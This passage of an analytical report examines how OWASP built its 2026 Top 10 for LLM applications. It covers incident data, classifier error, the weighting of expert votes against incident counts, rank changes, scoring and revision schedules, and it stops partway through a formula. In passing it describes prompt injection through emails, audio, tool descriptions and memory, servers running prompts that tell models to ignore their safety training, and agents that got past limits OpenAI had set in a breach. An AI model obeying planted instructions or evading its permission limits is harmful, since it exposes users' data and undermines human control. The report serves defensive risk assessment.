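For the 2026 edition, OWASP collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. According to ReversingLabs, the project then built classifiers, programs that read each record and assign it to a category. The classifiers sorted the 6,639 records that had enough detail. The project leaders gave this evidence a quarter of the weight in the final ranking, explaining that "a single noisy year" of data should not override experts' judgement. Their wording suggests that the records probably cover about a year.

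OWASP describes the records as "real-world AI security incidents". That description fits a database of harms better than a database of vulnerabilities. A vulnerability record shows that a product had a flaw, which a researcher often found and reported before any criminal found it. The collection therefore partly reflects where researchers looked.

The mix of sources can also change an entry's score. Invicti reports that Misinformation came near the top of OWASP's incident data, but Shifat and colleagues found no examples in their 100 advisories. Most of OWASP's Misinformation records therefore probably came from the database of harms, which would include cases such as a customer misled by a company's chatbot. If OWASP had taken more records from vulnerability databases and fewer from the harms database, Misinformation would have scored lower even if models misled people just as often.

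Prompt Injection shows a similar gap. It came third in the GitHub sample, but Infosecurity Magazine notes that it would have missed OWASP's top ten on raw counts alone. OWASP attributes the low count to successful defences. The counting rules could also explain part of the difference. Shifat and colleagues let one advisory count towards several entries, whereas a system that records only the main cause of each incident might put many of the same cases in other categories.

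The classifiers left 1,075 records unsorted, or 14% of the total. Leaving them out changes very little if they resemble the sorted records, but otherwise it could distort the shares of small entries the most. For example, an entry with 66 sorted records could make up anywhere from 0.9% of the whole collection, if none of the unsorted records belong to it, to 14.8%, if all of them do. Both extremes are unlikely, but even a tenth of the unsorted records would raise that entry's total to about 174. The same addition would increase an entry with 1,500 records by only about 7%.

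The unsorted records may differ from the rest. A report can be short because the vendor wants to reveal as little as possible or because nobody yet understands the attack, and the second reason applies most often to new techniques. OWASP could test this by picking 100 unsorted records at random, tracing each to its original source and sorting them by hand. The problem may grow because NIST now adds details to a smaller share of the entries it receives.

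### A worked example of classifier error

A classifier that sorts most records correctly can still be badly wrong about a rare entry. The numbers here are illustrative and do not describe OWASP's classifiers.

Suppose 1% of the 6,639 sorted records, about 66, belong to a given entry. The classifier finds 90% of them, which is 60, but also wrongly adds 2% of the other 6,573 records, which is 131. It reports 191 cases in total, almost three times the true number, and more than two thirds of them are mistakes.

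The same error rates have much less effect on a common entry:

| True share of records | True number | Correctly found | Wrongly added | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66 | 60 | 131 | 191 |
| 2% | 133 | 120 | 130 | 250 |
| 20% | 1,328 | 1,195 | 106 | 1,301 |

The total for the 20% entry is almost right because the mistakes in the two directions nearly cancel. The two rare entries both look far more common than they are. One is really twice as common as the other, but their reported figures differ by less than a third. This matters in the lower half of a top ten, where small differences can decide which risks make the list.

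Maintainers can correct the total if they know the classifier's error rates. If *T* of *N* records truly belong to the entry, the classifier reports 0.90*T* + 0.02(*N* − *T*) cases. Solving for *T* gives (reported − 0.02*N*) / 0.88, which brings the answer back to 66 for 191 reported cases and 6,639 records. But a small mistake in an error rate can change the result a lot. If maintainers assumed that the classifier wrongly added 1.5% of the other records instead of 2%, they would get a little over 100. Telling those two rates apart would take a hand-checked sample of several thousand records.

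Hand-checking isn't perfect either. Two members of Shifat's team independently labelled all 100 advisories using written guidelines. Their agreement scored 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is a good result for this kind of work, but the two still sometimes chose different entries for the same advisory. They settled the differences by discussion, which is practical for 100 records but much less so for 6,639.

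### Why new techniques leave few records

People who collect incident records usually search for words they already know. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset separate from OWASP's, draws on searches of vulnerability databases for 56 keywords. A report of a new kind of attack on an unfamiliar tool may contain none of these keywords.

A classifier can only assign a collected report to a category that exists. In 2026 OWASP put several new kinds of attack under old headings. For example, instructions hidden in audio went into Prompt Injection, and insecure code written by coding assistants went into Improper Output Handling. According to Respan, OWASP reasoned that thin new categories would have fragmented the list without improving it. This keeps the list short but makes growth in a particular kind of attack harder to spot. If attacks through audio doubled, the totals might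 show only a slightly larger number for Prompt Injection. Labelling each record with a technique from a catalogue such as ATLAS, as well as an OWASP entry, would make the increase visible.

Victims also have little reason to report attacks, and some don't know what happened to them. The firm that lost its invoices might blame an employee or record the theft as an ordinary data leak. Well-documented cases are therefore rare. OWASP's April 2026 round-up, which covered January 1 to April 11, listed eight incidents. Claw Times describes one of them, a campaign against Mexican government agencies in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude to help with reconnaissance and to develop exploits. The campaign began in late December 2025, more than three months before it appeared in the round-up.

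Research fills some of the gap, but a demonstration that an attack works is not an incident. If maintainers leave demonstrations out, a new technique scores zero until someone catches a criminal using it, but if they include them, the ranking partly reflects what researchers find interesting. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* includes them. It also has an entry for each type of attack in garak, a program that tests models for known weaknesses, even though nobody was attacked in those cases. The dataset labels each record as real-world, research, red-team or one of a few other categories, so users can count them separately.

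Duplicates can inflate the count, since a single well-known attack may appear in several databases. The dataset's software merges records that share a CVE number, source identifier or web address, or that have similar titles and dates. These rules are sensible, but they could merge two different attacks described in the same article. A merged record keeps the highest severity that any of its sources gave, which could make widely covered incidents look worse than obscure ones.

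### Misuse of open-weight models

Developers' threat reports have a large gap because they rely on the logs of a company's own service, which record nothing when someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer. *Silent Brothers*, a report from SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, points out that open weights end up in systems "the releasing lab will never observe".

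Victims can rarely supply the missing evidence. A fraudulent email written with a private model looks like any other. Hugging Face could not tell what kind of model was behind the July 2026 breach until OpenAI came forward. If a criminal had run similar agents on an open-weight model on their own hardware, no company could have come forward.

As a result, published cases of misuse over-represent closed models. Counts of the models named in developers' threat reports mostly reflect which companies keep logs and publish what they find, so they don't show that criminals prefer closed models. The lack of records for open-weight models doesn't prove that their misuse is common either. Maintainers need indirect evidence, and internet scans are one of the few ways to collect it on a large scale.

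### The SentinelLABS and Censys scan

SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that maps devices connected to the internet, published one such scan in January 2026. They looked for Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own hardware. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. Over 293 days, they found 175,108 exposed servers in 130 countries.

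The total overstates how many servers were available at any one time. The scan recorded 36% of the servers only once. Another 13% appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. SentinelLABS describes a lasting core of about 23,000 servers, which is the better figure for judging how many an attacker could rely on. Some servers that appeared once may have been the same machines under different addresses, since many home internet connections change address.

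Ollama servers list their models and what those models can do, so the researchers could collect this information without prompting any of the models. More than 48% of the servers advertised tool calling, which lets a model use other software, and 22% could process images. The researchers found 201 servers running standard prompts that told the model to ignore its safety training, and they call this a minimum because they could see only the prompts that servers exposed.

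The scan is good evidence of exposure. An outsider who finds one of these servers without a password can use it to write spam while the owner pays for the electricity. If the model can also call tools or search company documents, the outsider may be able to reach those too, which SentinelLABS considers the most serious risk it found. The scan gives a risk list useful evidence for Excessive Agency and Unbounded Consumption, drawn from machines that appear in no incident database.

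The scan is much weaker evidence of misuse. The researchers saw only what servers could do, and a server that advertises tool calling may have no valuable tools connected to it. A competent criminal also has no reason to leave a private model open to strangers, so a scan finds mainly careless owners. It misses every model that is behind a firewall or runs on software other than Ollama. The 201 servers with prompts against safety training are therefore very weak evidence of how many people use unrestricted models for crime.

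The researchers also had trouble finding out who was responsible. Between 16% and 19% of the results had no clear label, depending on how they classified the networks, and many servers were on home connections. A security team can ask a large cloud provider to shut down a dangerous server, but there may be nobody it can usefully contact about one on a home connection.

### Proposals for better reporting

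The easiest improvement would be to add a field to vulnerability databases that shows whether a language model was involved. Shifat and colleagues identify the lack of this field as a central limitation, and having it would have saved them from investigating 133 packages by hand. The person reporting the flaw could answer a yes-or-no question, which would add little work for database staff, who already have more than they can do. Some answers would be wrong. Asking for an OWASP entry as well would be harder, because trained researchers sometimes disagree about the right one. The label would also need to name the edition of the list. Shifat and colleagues published their labels in April 2026, and by August most of the entry numbers they used referred to different risks.

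Governments could also require companies to report. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, describes the new duty as "aimed elsewhere" than at Excessive Agency, which OWASP had moved up to third place the month before. An email assistant that has permission to send mail but doesn't need it may be working exactly as its maker intended, so there may be no vulnerability to report. The reports also go to authorities rather than a public database, because publishing a flaw before a fix exists would help attackers. Authorities could still release totals by type of weakness after a delay, which would give list maintainers most of what they need without identifying anyone.

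Evidence is hardest to collect for open-weight models. SentinelLABS calls for monitoring after release, vulnerability disclosure processes, and ways to coordinate responses to large-scale misuse. A disclosure process seems achievable, because a developer can publish a warning about its model even if it can't recall the copies. Monitoring is much less realistic, because many people run models privately so that no company can see what they type, and users could remove any monitoring software.

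Repeated scans would be more practical, particularly if researchers used the same method each time and covered other programs besides Ollama. They would show whether exposure is growing and which models people keep running. In the 2026 scan, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the top three model families however the researchers counted, and 48% of servers used the same compressed file format. A flaw in that format could affect a large share of these servers at once, and maintainers could learn of this shared risk without seeing any private conversations.

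## Ranking risks by expert vote and incident data

Choosing ten risks for a list requires some ranking, at least to decide which candidate comes tenth and which comes eleventh and is left out. Putting the ten in order is a separate choice. OWASP numbers them by importance rather than listing them alphabetically, so a team with one week for testing can start at the top. The drawback is that ranks don't show how much the risks differ in importance. The first and second may be almost equal, while the third is far less important.

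According to Respan, OWASP ranked risks only by a vote among practitioners before 2026. A vote can draw on what experienced testers know about attacks that their clients never made public. Voters can also weigh how bad an outcome would be, which a simple count of incidents leaves out, and they can choose a risk too new to have left any records.

But voters tend to think of the risks they work on. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer who created OWASP DockSec, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about and focus on, whereas incident data shows what has caused harm. If voters read the same reports and go to the same conferences, several hundred votes may represent far fewer independent opinions. Some voters may also have products to sell. Constantin points out that Steve Wilson, who led the 2026 edition with Rock Lambros, is also chief AI officer at the security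 company Exabeam, and advises readers to keep both roles in mind.

### A quarter of the weight for incident data

In 2026, OWASP weighted the expert vote at 75% and the incident records at 25%. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders considered 25% enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the records differed widely, but not enough to change the whole list based on imperfect data.

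The leaders' concern about relying on a single noisy year will weaken as records build up, because several years of data would even out chance swings. OWASP could then give the data more weight. But more years won't correct errors that repeat every year, such as undercounting attacks because some victims never report them. If those errors are the main problem, giving the data a low weight makes sense for much longer.

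Using the same weight for every entry is also crude. A flaw in a downloaded component is often well documented in a vulnerability database, while the theft of invoices through an email assistant may leave no record there. OWASP could give the data more weight for supply chain flaws than for prompt injection. That would probably be more accurate, but it would also give the project leaders more room to produce the ranking they expected.

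OWASP's older list for web applications has much better data. According to Respan, that list draws on contributed data covering more than 2.8 million applications, so analysts can estimate what share of them has a given flaw. Incident records leave out products that had no incident. A rise in Excessive Agency cases could therefore mean that agents have become more dangerous or just that companies run more of them.

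### Rank changes from 2025 to 2026

Invicti gives the old and new position of each entry:

| Entry | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | None |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | None |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 3 | Up 3 |
| Supply Chain | 3 | 4 | Down 1 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | 5 | Down 1 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 6 | Up 4 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Up 2 |
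| Hidden Context Exposure (formerly System Prompt Leakage) | 7 | 8 | Down 1 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Down 1 |
| Improper Output Handling | 5 | 10 | Down 5 |

Eight of the ten entries changed position, but the moves of four entries explain all the changes. Excessive Agency, Unbounded Consumption and Misinformation rose, and Improper Output Handling fell. The other six kept the same order relative to one another. Supply Chain, for example, dropped from third to fourth only because Excessive Agency passed it.

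A risk can fall in rank even as it causes more incidents. Suppose output handling caused 100 incidents one year and 150 the next, while five other risks went from 80 each to 300 each. Output handling would drop five places. Patel made this point to ReversingLabs about the entry's fall to last place, calling it "a relative move on a crowded list". A team would be making a mistake if it stopped testing output handling because of its lower rank.

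Patel also says Improper Output Handling fell because everything above it became more urgent, which may be true but can't be inferred from the ranks alone. Hidden Context Exposure and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses both overtook it, even though each fell one place. The list would be the same whether those two risks became more urgent or output handling became less urgent.

The two editions are also hard to compare because OWASP changed its method between them. An entry can move because practitioners changed their minds or because the ranking now includes incident data. According to Invicti, voters in 2026 still put Misinformation near the bottom, so its rise from ninth to seventh is probably due more to the data than to a change of opinion. OWASP could separate the two causes by publishing the 2026 ranking by vote alone alongside the final one.

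### Why averaging the ranks would not keep prompt injection first

Prompt Injection came first in the vote but would have ranked outside the top ten on incident data alone. Accounts of the new edition by ReversingLabs, Invicti and Respan give the weights but not the formula that combines votes and incident counts into a single ranking. The most obvious formula, a weighted average of the ranks, doesn't produce the published order.

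Suppose there were 20 candidates, and each rank is converted to a score of (20 − rank) / 19, so first place gets 1 and last place gets 0. The final score is three quarters of the vote score plus one quarter of the data score. The ranks below are assumptions chosen to fit what OWASP has said about each entry.

| Entry | Rank in vote | Rank in data | Vote score | Data score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
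| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Excessive Agency | 3 | 3 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

Prompt Injection ends up third. The order would be the same with 20 candidates or 200, because the scores fall by the same amount with each rank. Prompt Injection's average rank is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75. Even if it had come eleventh in the data, its average would be 3.5. It would have to come fourth or better in the data to beat a risk that came second on both measures.

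Misinformation came ninth in the vote and first in the data. The same formula gives it a weighted average rank of exactly 7, which is the place it got. Each place of difference between the two sources moves the average only a quarter of a place from the vote rank, so the data has to differ a great deal from the vote to have much effect.

OWASP could have kept Prompt Injection first by combining scores instead of ranks, so that the size of each lead counted. Suppose voters gave Prompt Injection 100 points and Sensitive Information Disclosure 60, while the incident data gave them 10 and 100. With the vote weighted at 75% and the incident data at 25%, the totals would be 77.5 and 70, and Prompt Injection would win because of its large lead in the vote. The project might also have adjusted the incident counts before combining them with the votes. Infosecurity Magazine and Respan both say that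 Prompt Injection drops out on "raw" counts, which is consistent with such an adjustment.

Alternatively, the project leaders may have made an exception. ReversingLabs reports that the balance between vote and data determines every final ranking, which suggests a fixed formula. Invicti says Prompt Injection is still first mainly because of the leaders' explanation for the low count, which sounds more like a judgement made after seeing the numbers. If they did make an exception, the data had no real influence on the top place. Anyone with the vote totals, the incident counts for each entry and the formula could check whether they did.

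### Testing the "defense effect"

The leaders attribute the low count to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes the edition as saying that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, spending on defence keeps the count low, and the attacks would return if companies stopped spending.

That is plausible, but a low count has other possible causes. Attackers may have little interest in prompt injection because stolen passwords are easier to use. Victims may not report it. Or the cases may be in the records under another entry. Each explanation predicts something different:

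| Cause of the low count | Attempts in product logs | Attacks by hired testers | Private files of firms that investigate breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good defences | Many | Mostly fail | Few cases |
| Little interest from attackers | Few | May succeed or fail | Few cases |
| Poor reporting | Many | Often succeed | Many cases that never became public |
| Filing under other entries | Many | Often succeed | Many cases, some of them public under other headings |

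The filing explanation is the easiest to test because OWASP already has the records. A few people could label several hundred randomly chosen records with every entry that applies, as Shifat and colleagues did with GitHub advisories. Prompt Injection ranked much higher in the GitHub sample, so filing probably explains some of the gap, though the two sets of records came from different sources.

Testing whether defences explain the low count takes more work. If they do, products without them should suffer many more successful injections per attempt. Injections through images or audio, which Invicti considers mostly undefended, should also succeed more often than those through typed text. If they don't, the explanation is less convincing.

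Some of what OWASP's own people say seems to conflict with the idea that defences have kept nearly all incidents out of the public record. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. The edition also tells developers to assume that the model will be fooled.

Both can be true if the useful defences are outside the model. The email assistant may still follow the hidden instruction, but it can't send mail without approval, so no invoices leave the firm. Product logs would then record many cases of models following hidden instructions but few losses. Companies have these logs but rarely publish them. Even rough totals from a few large providers would help.

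A list can rank risks as they stand before defences are applied or after. Prompt injection, for example, is a very high risk without any defences but may be a fairly low one in a well-defended product. Voters seem to have ranked risks before defences, while incident records show something closer to the risk that remains after them. A start-up building its first assistant needs the ranking before defences, but a bank that already spends heavily on filters and permission checks would learn more from the ranking after them, since it wants to know what to spend on next.

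Whatever OWASP decides, it should apply the defence effect to every entry. Developers have known for decades how to check untrusted text before a browser or database uses it, so good defences might also be holding down the count for Improper Output Handling. If the project used this explanation only when the data contradicted an entry it favoured, the data would be much less useful as a check.

### Why Misinformation scored low in the vote

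Misinformation, by contrast, ranked low in the vote but high in the incident data. Invicti calls this the widest gap on the list and thinks many teams still judge the risk by how people used to use language models. In a chat window, a wrong answer misleads one reader, who may notice the mistake, but inside an agent it can trigger an action. In Invicti's hypothetical example, a coding assistant reports a critical flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

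The voters may have had good reasons, however. Many of them test security for a living and may see factual errors as somebody else's job. They may also have considered severity, which a simple count ignores: an error that wastes three hours and the theft of a customer database are one incident each. Without severity labels on the records, nobody can tell whether the voters overlooked a serious risk or correctly discounted many minor incidents.

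Invicti says the rise to seventh place is "probably still conservative", but that is hard to judge because the count depends heavily on which databases OWASP chose. In both of the big disagreements between the vote and the incident data, OWASP favored the source that ranked the risk higher, which was the vote for Prompt Injection and the data for Misinformation. This is a cautious approach, but the list has only ten places, so moving one risk up pushes another down.

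### Maccherone's objection to limiting agency

The vote and the data agreed on Excessive Agency, but its new position still has critics. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency", as long as it is directed at the right thing. He argues that a system can repair itself only if people give it enough agency, so companies that restrict their agents will make them worse at finding and closing their own security gaps.

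Maccherone also doubts that companies can approve an agent's behaviour in advance. A security team can review ordinary software before release because the code stays the same, but an agent decides what to do while it runs and may act differently each time. He expects companies to respond to the new list by adding more approval steps, and he would rather they detected failures quickly, found the exact cause and let the system adapt.

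People who favour containment reply that limiting what an agent can reach doesn't require predicting what it will do. Dave Hayes of the login software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that permissions can follow fixed rules even when the model's behaviour is probabilistic. An agent that can open only one customer record can't leak the whole database, even if someone fools it. Constantin reports that Wilson recommends read-only tools, requests that carry only the user's permissions, a checkpoint between the model and other systems, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

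The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because OWASP's entry concerns agency beyond what the job requires. An agent that repairs software needs to change code, so that permission isn't excessive, but access to the payroll database would be. The agent could work freely on a copy of the system and submit its fix for a separate check before anything reaches customers.

Maccherone is right that permissions alone are not enough. The agents in July's Hugging Face breach got past the limits OpenAI had set, and fast detection matters most in such cases. But this argument is about remedies and doesn't show that Excessive Agency causes less harm than its third place suggests. If anything, it should rank high because agents can do more when they go wrong.

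### Lists without ranks

Some reference works, such as MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's *AI Exchange*, avoid these arguments because they have no top ten. Contributors keep revising the *AI Exchange*, a free 384-page guide to securing AI systems. Its maintainers can add a new threat without removing another, but readers have to set their own priorities.

The 2026 LLM list also arranges its entries in a second way that ignores rank. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, an article on a Taiwanese technology forum, describes a diagram of three rings. The outer ring holds the ways into a system, the middle ring holds four entries that make an attack worse (Excessive Agency, Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Improper Output Handling), and the centre holds the final harms. Attackers work inwards, while defenders start from the harm they can least tolerate and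 work outwards.

Eric concludes that which entry to fix first depends on the organization. A hospital may worry most about leaked records, while a small company with a free chatbot may worry most about the bill for running it. The diagram also shows why Improper Output Handling should not be neglected even though it ranks tenth, the last place on the list, since it can turn a harmless injection into stolen data.

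Ranking defences might be more useful than ranking risks. Eric reviewed the recommended defences and found that six of the ten entries relied on the same few measures: minimal permissions, access checks outside the model, and checks on data when other software uses it. A team that cuts its assistant's permissions therefore makes progress on several entries at once, whatever their rank.

### Severity scores for individual flaws

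Security teams also use scores to decide which flaw to fix first, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw from 0 to 10 by how easy it is to exploit and how much damage it could do. OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for flaws in AI products. *OWASP*, an online profile of the foundation, dates version 0.8 to March 19, 2026, and describes it as the first AI-specific system to extend CVSS 4.0.

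A simplified calculation shows why AI products might need an extension. The formula and numbers here are invented and are not those of AIVSS. Suppose a flaw in the email assistant has an ordinary severity of 6. The assessor then gives the assistant 0, 0.5 or 1 point for each of four features that could make the damage worse:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Acts without approval | 1 |
| Reads content from strangers | 1 |
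| Keeps notes between sessions | 0.5 |
| Works with other agents | 0 |

The total is 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%. The formula adds 62.5% of the gap between the ordinary severity of 6 and the maximum of 10, so the score is 6 + 0.625 × (10 − 6) = 8.5. If the firm makes the assistant ask for approval before it sends anything, the total falls to 1.5 points and the score to 7.5, because the score depends on what the assistant can do with the flaw as well as on the flaw itself.

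The result depends heavily on the choice of features and on giving them equal weight. With equal weights, approval before sending counts as much as blocking all content from strangers, though nobody has shown that the two are equally valuable. Decimal scores can look more exact than the judgements behind them, and two assessors may well disagree about the half points.

Severity scores can't easily replace the vote either, because each score rates one flaw in one product. To rank whole entries, OWASP would have to combine many scores. Suppose one entry had two flaws that scored 9 and another had thirty that scored 4. The first would rank as worse by average score (9 against 4), but the second would rank as worse by total score (120 against 18). The maintainers would still have to decide whether rare, severe harm matters more than frequent, minor harm.

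Scores are more useful after testing. The firm with the email assistant can use the OWASP list to decide what to look for and then score what it finds. It may need to fix an output handling flaw from the bottom of the list first, because that flaw lets a stranger's email run code in the finance director's browser.

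## Choosing how often to revise

A ranking starts to age when its maintainers stop editing it. Its age when they replace it depends largely on the revision interval, the time between two editions.

OWASP produced its first LLM list quickly, starting work in spring 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*, and releasing it that August. Version 1.1 followed in October. Security Boulevard's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM update bridges the gap* reports that it kept the same ten risks, added a diagram of how data moves through a typical LLM product and clarified some of the text. The entries on insecure output handling and excessive agency, for instance, had confused readers by using similar examples.

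OWASP (2024) announced the 2025 edition on November 17, 2024, and OWASP dates the 2026 edition to August 3, 2026. The gap between full editions grew from about 15 months to 20.5. Some readers probably heard about the 2026 edition even later, because OWASP didn't formally announce it until September 2.

### The plan for two updates a year

Scott Clinton, who co-led the project, said OWASP planned to speed up its updates to the list to twice a year from 2025, because threats to LLM products were changing faster than threats to older software. On that schedule, three updates would have been due by the middle of 2026, but OWASP published none until August.

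OWASP doesn't seem to have explained publicly why the plan failed, but its record suggests likely reasons. The project had already missed a looser deadline. Mello reports in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM 2.0* that in early 2024 Steve Wilson expected drafts that spring and possibly a finished version by summer, but that version came out in November. Wilson had also said that "everything is on the table", including how to classify the risks, and a revision that reopens every question is hard to finish in six months.

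The plan also conflicted with the wish to use more data, because six months between editions would have left the project with far fewer new records each time. Wilson told Mello that CVE descriptions were poorly suited to recording LLM risks, so the team was working with MITRE and others on a standard way to record them. He told ReversingLabs that the project did not have enough data to influence the ranking until 2026.

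When OWASP released the agentic Top 10 in December 2025, the project's volunteers also had other publications to work on, including a practical guide to securing agents, a practice application for testers and a quarterly map of security products. The quarterly map suggests that the project can update some documents frequently, but updating a map of products doesn't require people to agree on which risk matters most.

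Translation adds work after the English text is finished. In autumn 2023, Security Boulevard reported that OWASP was translating the list into ten languages and had almost finished the Chinese and Hindi versions. Two editions a year would require 20 translations, and readers who rely on a translation may get it only a few months before the next edition replaces it.

### Release records of the other frameworks

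The other frameworks range from continuous editing to a single edition that took about four years.

| Framework | Release record | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | August 2023, November 2024, August 2026, with a minor update in October 2023 | 15 months, then 20.5 |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | December 2025 | One edition so far |
| MITRE ATLAS | 18 updates from June 2021 to October 2025, monthly releases since spring 2026 | About 3 months, then 1 |
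| NIST AI 100-2 | January 2024, March 2025 | About 14 months |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Continuous edits | None |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | October 2026, after work began in 2022 | One edition so far |

MITRE used to release new versions of ATLAS at irregular intervals. Its *Updates* (2025) lists some releases in consecutive months and a seven-month gap in 2024. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes the move to monthly releases. Anyone can propose a technique, a defence or a case study, and new submission tools make this easier. MITRE can add one technique without reconsidering the rest, because ATLAS does not rank its entries or limit them to ten. A research centre also supports ATLAS, and 16 organisations, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, contributed to the latest phase of work.

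MITRE has kept up a twice-yearly schedule for ATT&CK, its catalogue of techniques used against ordinary computer systems. MITRE's *Version History* shows a major release every April and October from October 2020 to April 2026, and another followed in October 2026. So the schedule OWASP planned is feasible for a large security catalogue, at least if it has paid staff and doesn't put the order of its contents to a vote.

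A small group of named authors writes NIST AI 100-2, so they don't need a community vote. They still have to draft the text, publish it for comment, respond to the comments and pass NIST's editorial review. The first edition took about ten months to go from public draft in March 2023 to publication in January 2024.

The AI Exchange has the shortest process. A contributor proposes a change, an editor reviews it and the new text goes online. But a team that tested its product against the guide in March may find different text there in June, with no new edition number to mark the change.

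ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on security threats to AI systems, went through the slowest process. National standards bodies have to agree on such a text through several rounds of drafting, comments and votes. The working group started in 2022, according to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a page by an information security consultancy. Public comments on a draft closed on July 9, 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). Revising the draft took another eight months. The standard reached the final-draft stage on March 12, 2026, and was published seven months later, on October 14 (ISO/IEC, 2026).

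The finished standard covers prompt injection, so the committee did update its ideas after 2022. But IsecT's *AI security standard 27090* (2026) criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks and giving too little attention to accidents, insiders and harm to people outside the organisation that owns the system. IsecT argues that the committee could have predicted some of these risks, so the slow process explains only part of the narrow scope. It also accepts that a good standard can eventually stabilise a market. A buyer can write a fixed text into a ten-year contract much more easily than a web page that changes every week.

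### The average delay before a technique appears

The delay depends on both the revision interval, *T*, and how long before publication maintainers stop accepting new material, *F*. Both are measured in months.

A technique that becomes known just before the freeze waits *F* months. One that becomes known just after it misses that edition and waits *T* + *F* months for the next. If new techniques appear at a steady rate, the average is halfway between the two:

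average delay = *T*/2 + *F*

The 2026 OWASP edition came out 20.5 months after the previous one (*T*). OWASP hasn't published a freeze date, so suppose the list was frozen 3 months before publication (*F*). The average delay in adding a technique is then 10.25 + 3 = 13.25 months, and the longest is 23.5 months. If two techniques worth including appear each month, the current list is missing about 26 of them on average.

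The values in the other rows are assumed, except for ATLAS's monthly interval and ISO/IEC 27090's seven months between final draft and publication. The five-year interval is ISO's usual limit between reviews of a standard.

| Schedule | *T* | *F* | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly catalogue, like ATLAS now | 1 | 0.5 | 1 month |
| Twice-yearly list with a short freeze | 6 | 1 | 4 months |
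| Twice-yearly list with a long freeze | 6 | 3 | 6 months |
| OWASP's latest interval | 20.5 | 3 | 13.25 months |
| Formal standard revised after five years | 60 | 7 | 37 months |

When a list is published every six months with a three-month freeze, cutting the freeze to one month saves two months on average, while publishing every three months saves one and a half. Maintainers who can't publish more often may still be able to make the list noticeably more current by speeding up the final review.

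### Delays for six attacks

The formula assumes that maintainers include each technique at the first opportunity, but they often don't. The table below shows how long six attacks took to reach an OWASP Top 10 and ATLAS, rounded to the nearest month.

| Attack | First public description | First OWASP Top 10 to cover it | Delay | Added to ATLAS | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | August 2023, LLM list | 5 | October 2023 | 8 |
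| Hostile documents in a store that a model searches | February 2024 | November 2024, LLM list | 9 | March 2025 | 13 |
| Hostile notes in an assistant's memory | May 2024 | December 2025, agentic list | 19 | September 2025 | 16 |
| Prompts that make a reasoning model do needless, costly work | February 2025 | August 2026, LLM list | 18 | March 2026 | 14 |
| Hidden instructions in a tool's description | April 2025 | December 2025, agentic list | 8 | March 2026 | 12 |
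| Malware that receives commands through an AI service | November 2025 | None | None | December 2025 | 2 |

The ATLAS dates are the creation dates in MITRE's July 2026 catalogue. The first descriptions are the earliest well-known ones: Kai Greshake and colleagues' paper on indirect injection, Wei Zou and colleagues' paper on planted documents, Johann Rehberger's work on ChatGPT's memory, the *OverThink* paper on reasoning models, Invariant Labs' warning about tools, and Microsoft's report on the SesameOp backdoor. Some starting points are debatable. Greshake and colleagues had already discussed attacks that persist in memory, and counting from their paper would nearly double the delays in the memory row.

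For the five attacks that reached both lists, the average delay was about 12 months for OWASP and 13 for ATLAS, even though ATLAS came out far more often. With three months between releases and an assumed freeze of one month, the formula predicts an average delay of 2.5 months for ATLAS. Something other than the release schedule must account for most of the remaining ten months or so.

After the memory attack was first described, MITRE released four updates to ATLAS before the one that included it. MITRE added the technique as part of a batch of agent techniques it developed with Zenity, so the delay ended when someone wrote the attack up.

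MITRE may also have wanted evidence before adding a technique. The generative AI techniques it added in 2023 drew on cases that users or researchers had found that year. In one, a malicious website could take control of a ChatGPT session through a plugin and steal the conversation history. MITRE probably added SesameOp to ATLAS so quickly because Microsoft had already documented a real attacker using it.

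Six attacks are too few to prove much, and a different six could reverse the small difference between OWASP and ATLAS. The dates can also mislead. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* says that a February 2026 release added "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool", so ATLAS covered part of the problem with tools a month before the date in the table.

Broad wording can also make a delay look longer than it was. MITRE cites OWASP's 2025 edition when it describes prompts that take a lot of computing power to answer. That edition came out before *OverThink*, so a careful reader could have applied its advice to reasoning models without waiting for the 2026 text. The 18 months in the table measure how long OWASP took to name the problem explicitly.

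### Costs of revising too often or too rarely

A simple model shows what maintainers have to weigh. Let *R* be the cost of one revision, including the volunteers' time and the work that users do to adopt it. Let *D* be the harm from delaying one month's worth of new techniques by one month. The average cost per month is then:

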